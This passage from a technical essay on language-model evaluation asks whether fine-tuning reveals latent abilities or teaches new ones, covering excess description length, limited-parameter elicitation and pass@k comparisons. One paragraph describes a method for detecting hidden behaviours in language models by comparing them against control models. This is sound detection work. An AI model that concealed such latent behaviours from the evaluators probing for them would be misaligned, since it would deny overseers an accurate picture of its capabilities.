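A few-shot score can also look too low when fine-tuning has taught the model something new. The version of Olmo-3-7B trained by reinforcement learning scored 36 points higher on MATH-500 than the base model did with four exemplars. But most of that ability was probably already in the base model, since Wang and colleagues matched the trained version's score with the base model by fixing two opening tokens.

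DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Yue and colleagues found that the resulting model clearly beat the original Qwen model at every number of tries they tested. They conclude that the distilled model learned new ways of reasoning from R1. If so, its higher score is not evidence that few-shot exemplars had underestimated the original. The original might still have solved the extra problems with a better prompt or far more tries, but teaching explains this result better than it explains the reinforcement learning results.

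Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that accuracy before and after training can't show whether the model already had a hidden ability or lacked it and learned it, since the score can start equally low and rise in both cases. They propose measuring how much useful information the model absorbs during training.

The measure treats prediction as compression. If a model gives the correct label a probability p, encoding that label takes −log₂ p bits, so a coin-flip guess costs 1 bit and a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. Let ℓᵢ be the cost of the i-th training label just before the model trains on it, and let L be the average cost of a new label after training. With n examples, the excess description length is

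EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

In an invented example, two models train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and both start at a loss of 1 bit per label and end at 0.1. The first model drops to 0.1 after 10 examples, so its total loss is 10 + 99 = 109 bits. Its EDL is that total minus the 100 bits that 1,000 labels would take at 0.1 each, which is 9 bits. The second improves steadily through all 1,000 examples, so its total is about 550 bits and its EDL about 450. The two models have the same loss before and after training, but the second had to learn about 50 times as much.

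A low value suggests, but doesn't prove, that training revealed an ability the model already had. A model could learn the invented rule about poems and the sun from very little information, even though the rule was new to it. The measure also counts what a model learns about the answer format, which Donoway and colleagues expect it to pick up early in training, so a tester should fix the format before using the measure.

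Other experiments restrict training to limit how much a model can learn from it. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can store at most 1,600 bits, or about 200 characters of plain text, which is enough to elicit an existing skill but hardly enough to teach competition mathematics. *Bits That Count* similarly finds that a few bits from a single example can elicit much of a model's maximum performance when the model already has the ability.

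*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses control models to help tell whether fine-tuning reveals a behaviour or teaches it. It takes a model suspected of having the behaviour, trains a random fraction of its parameters for 100 steps, and divides the result by what the same model reaches when all its parameters can change. It then repeats this on models of similar size that shouldn't have the behaviour. If the suspected model needs far fewer trainable parameters than the controls to show the behaviour, the behaviour was probably there already. If all the models learn it equally easily, the task may just be easy to teach.

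### How the reference changes the gap

Yandex's two checkpoints show how much the choice of reference can matter. On problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports a pass@32 of 24.3% before the reasoning stage and 96.9% after it. Yandex then fine-tuned both versions in the same way and compared them on single answers. The later version led by only 3.8 points on HMMT and 6.6 on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems.

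Part of the contrast arises because pass@32 counts a problem as solved if any of 32 tries succeeds. If all the HMMT problems were equally hard, the two pass@32 scores would correspond to single-try success rates of about 1% and 10%. A 9-point difference in single-try success would then look like a 73-point difference in what the models can solve.

The fine-tuning may also have revealed reasoning that the earlier version already had but rarely used, or it may have taught that version much of what the later one learned in pretraining. Measuring the EDL of both versions during fine-tuning would help show which happened. If the earlier version caught up after a few examples, its low pass@32 was mostly an underestimate. If it needed thousands, much of the ability was probably missing.
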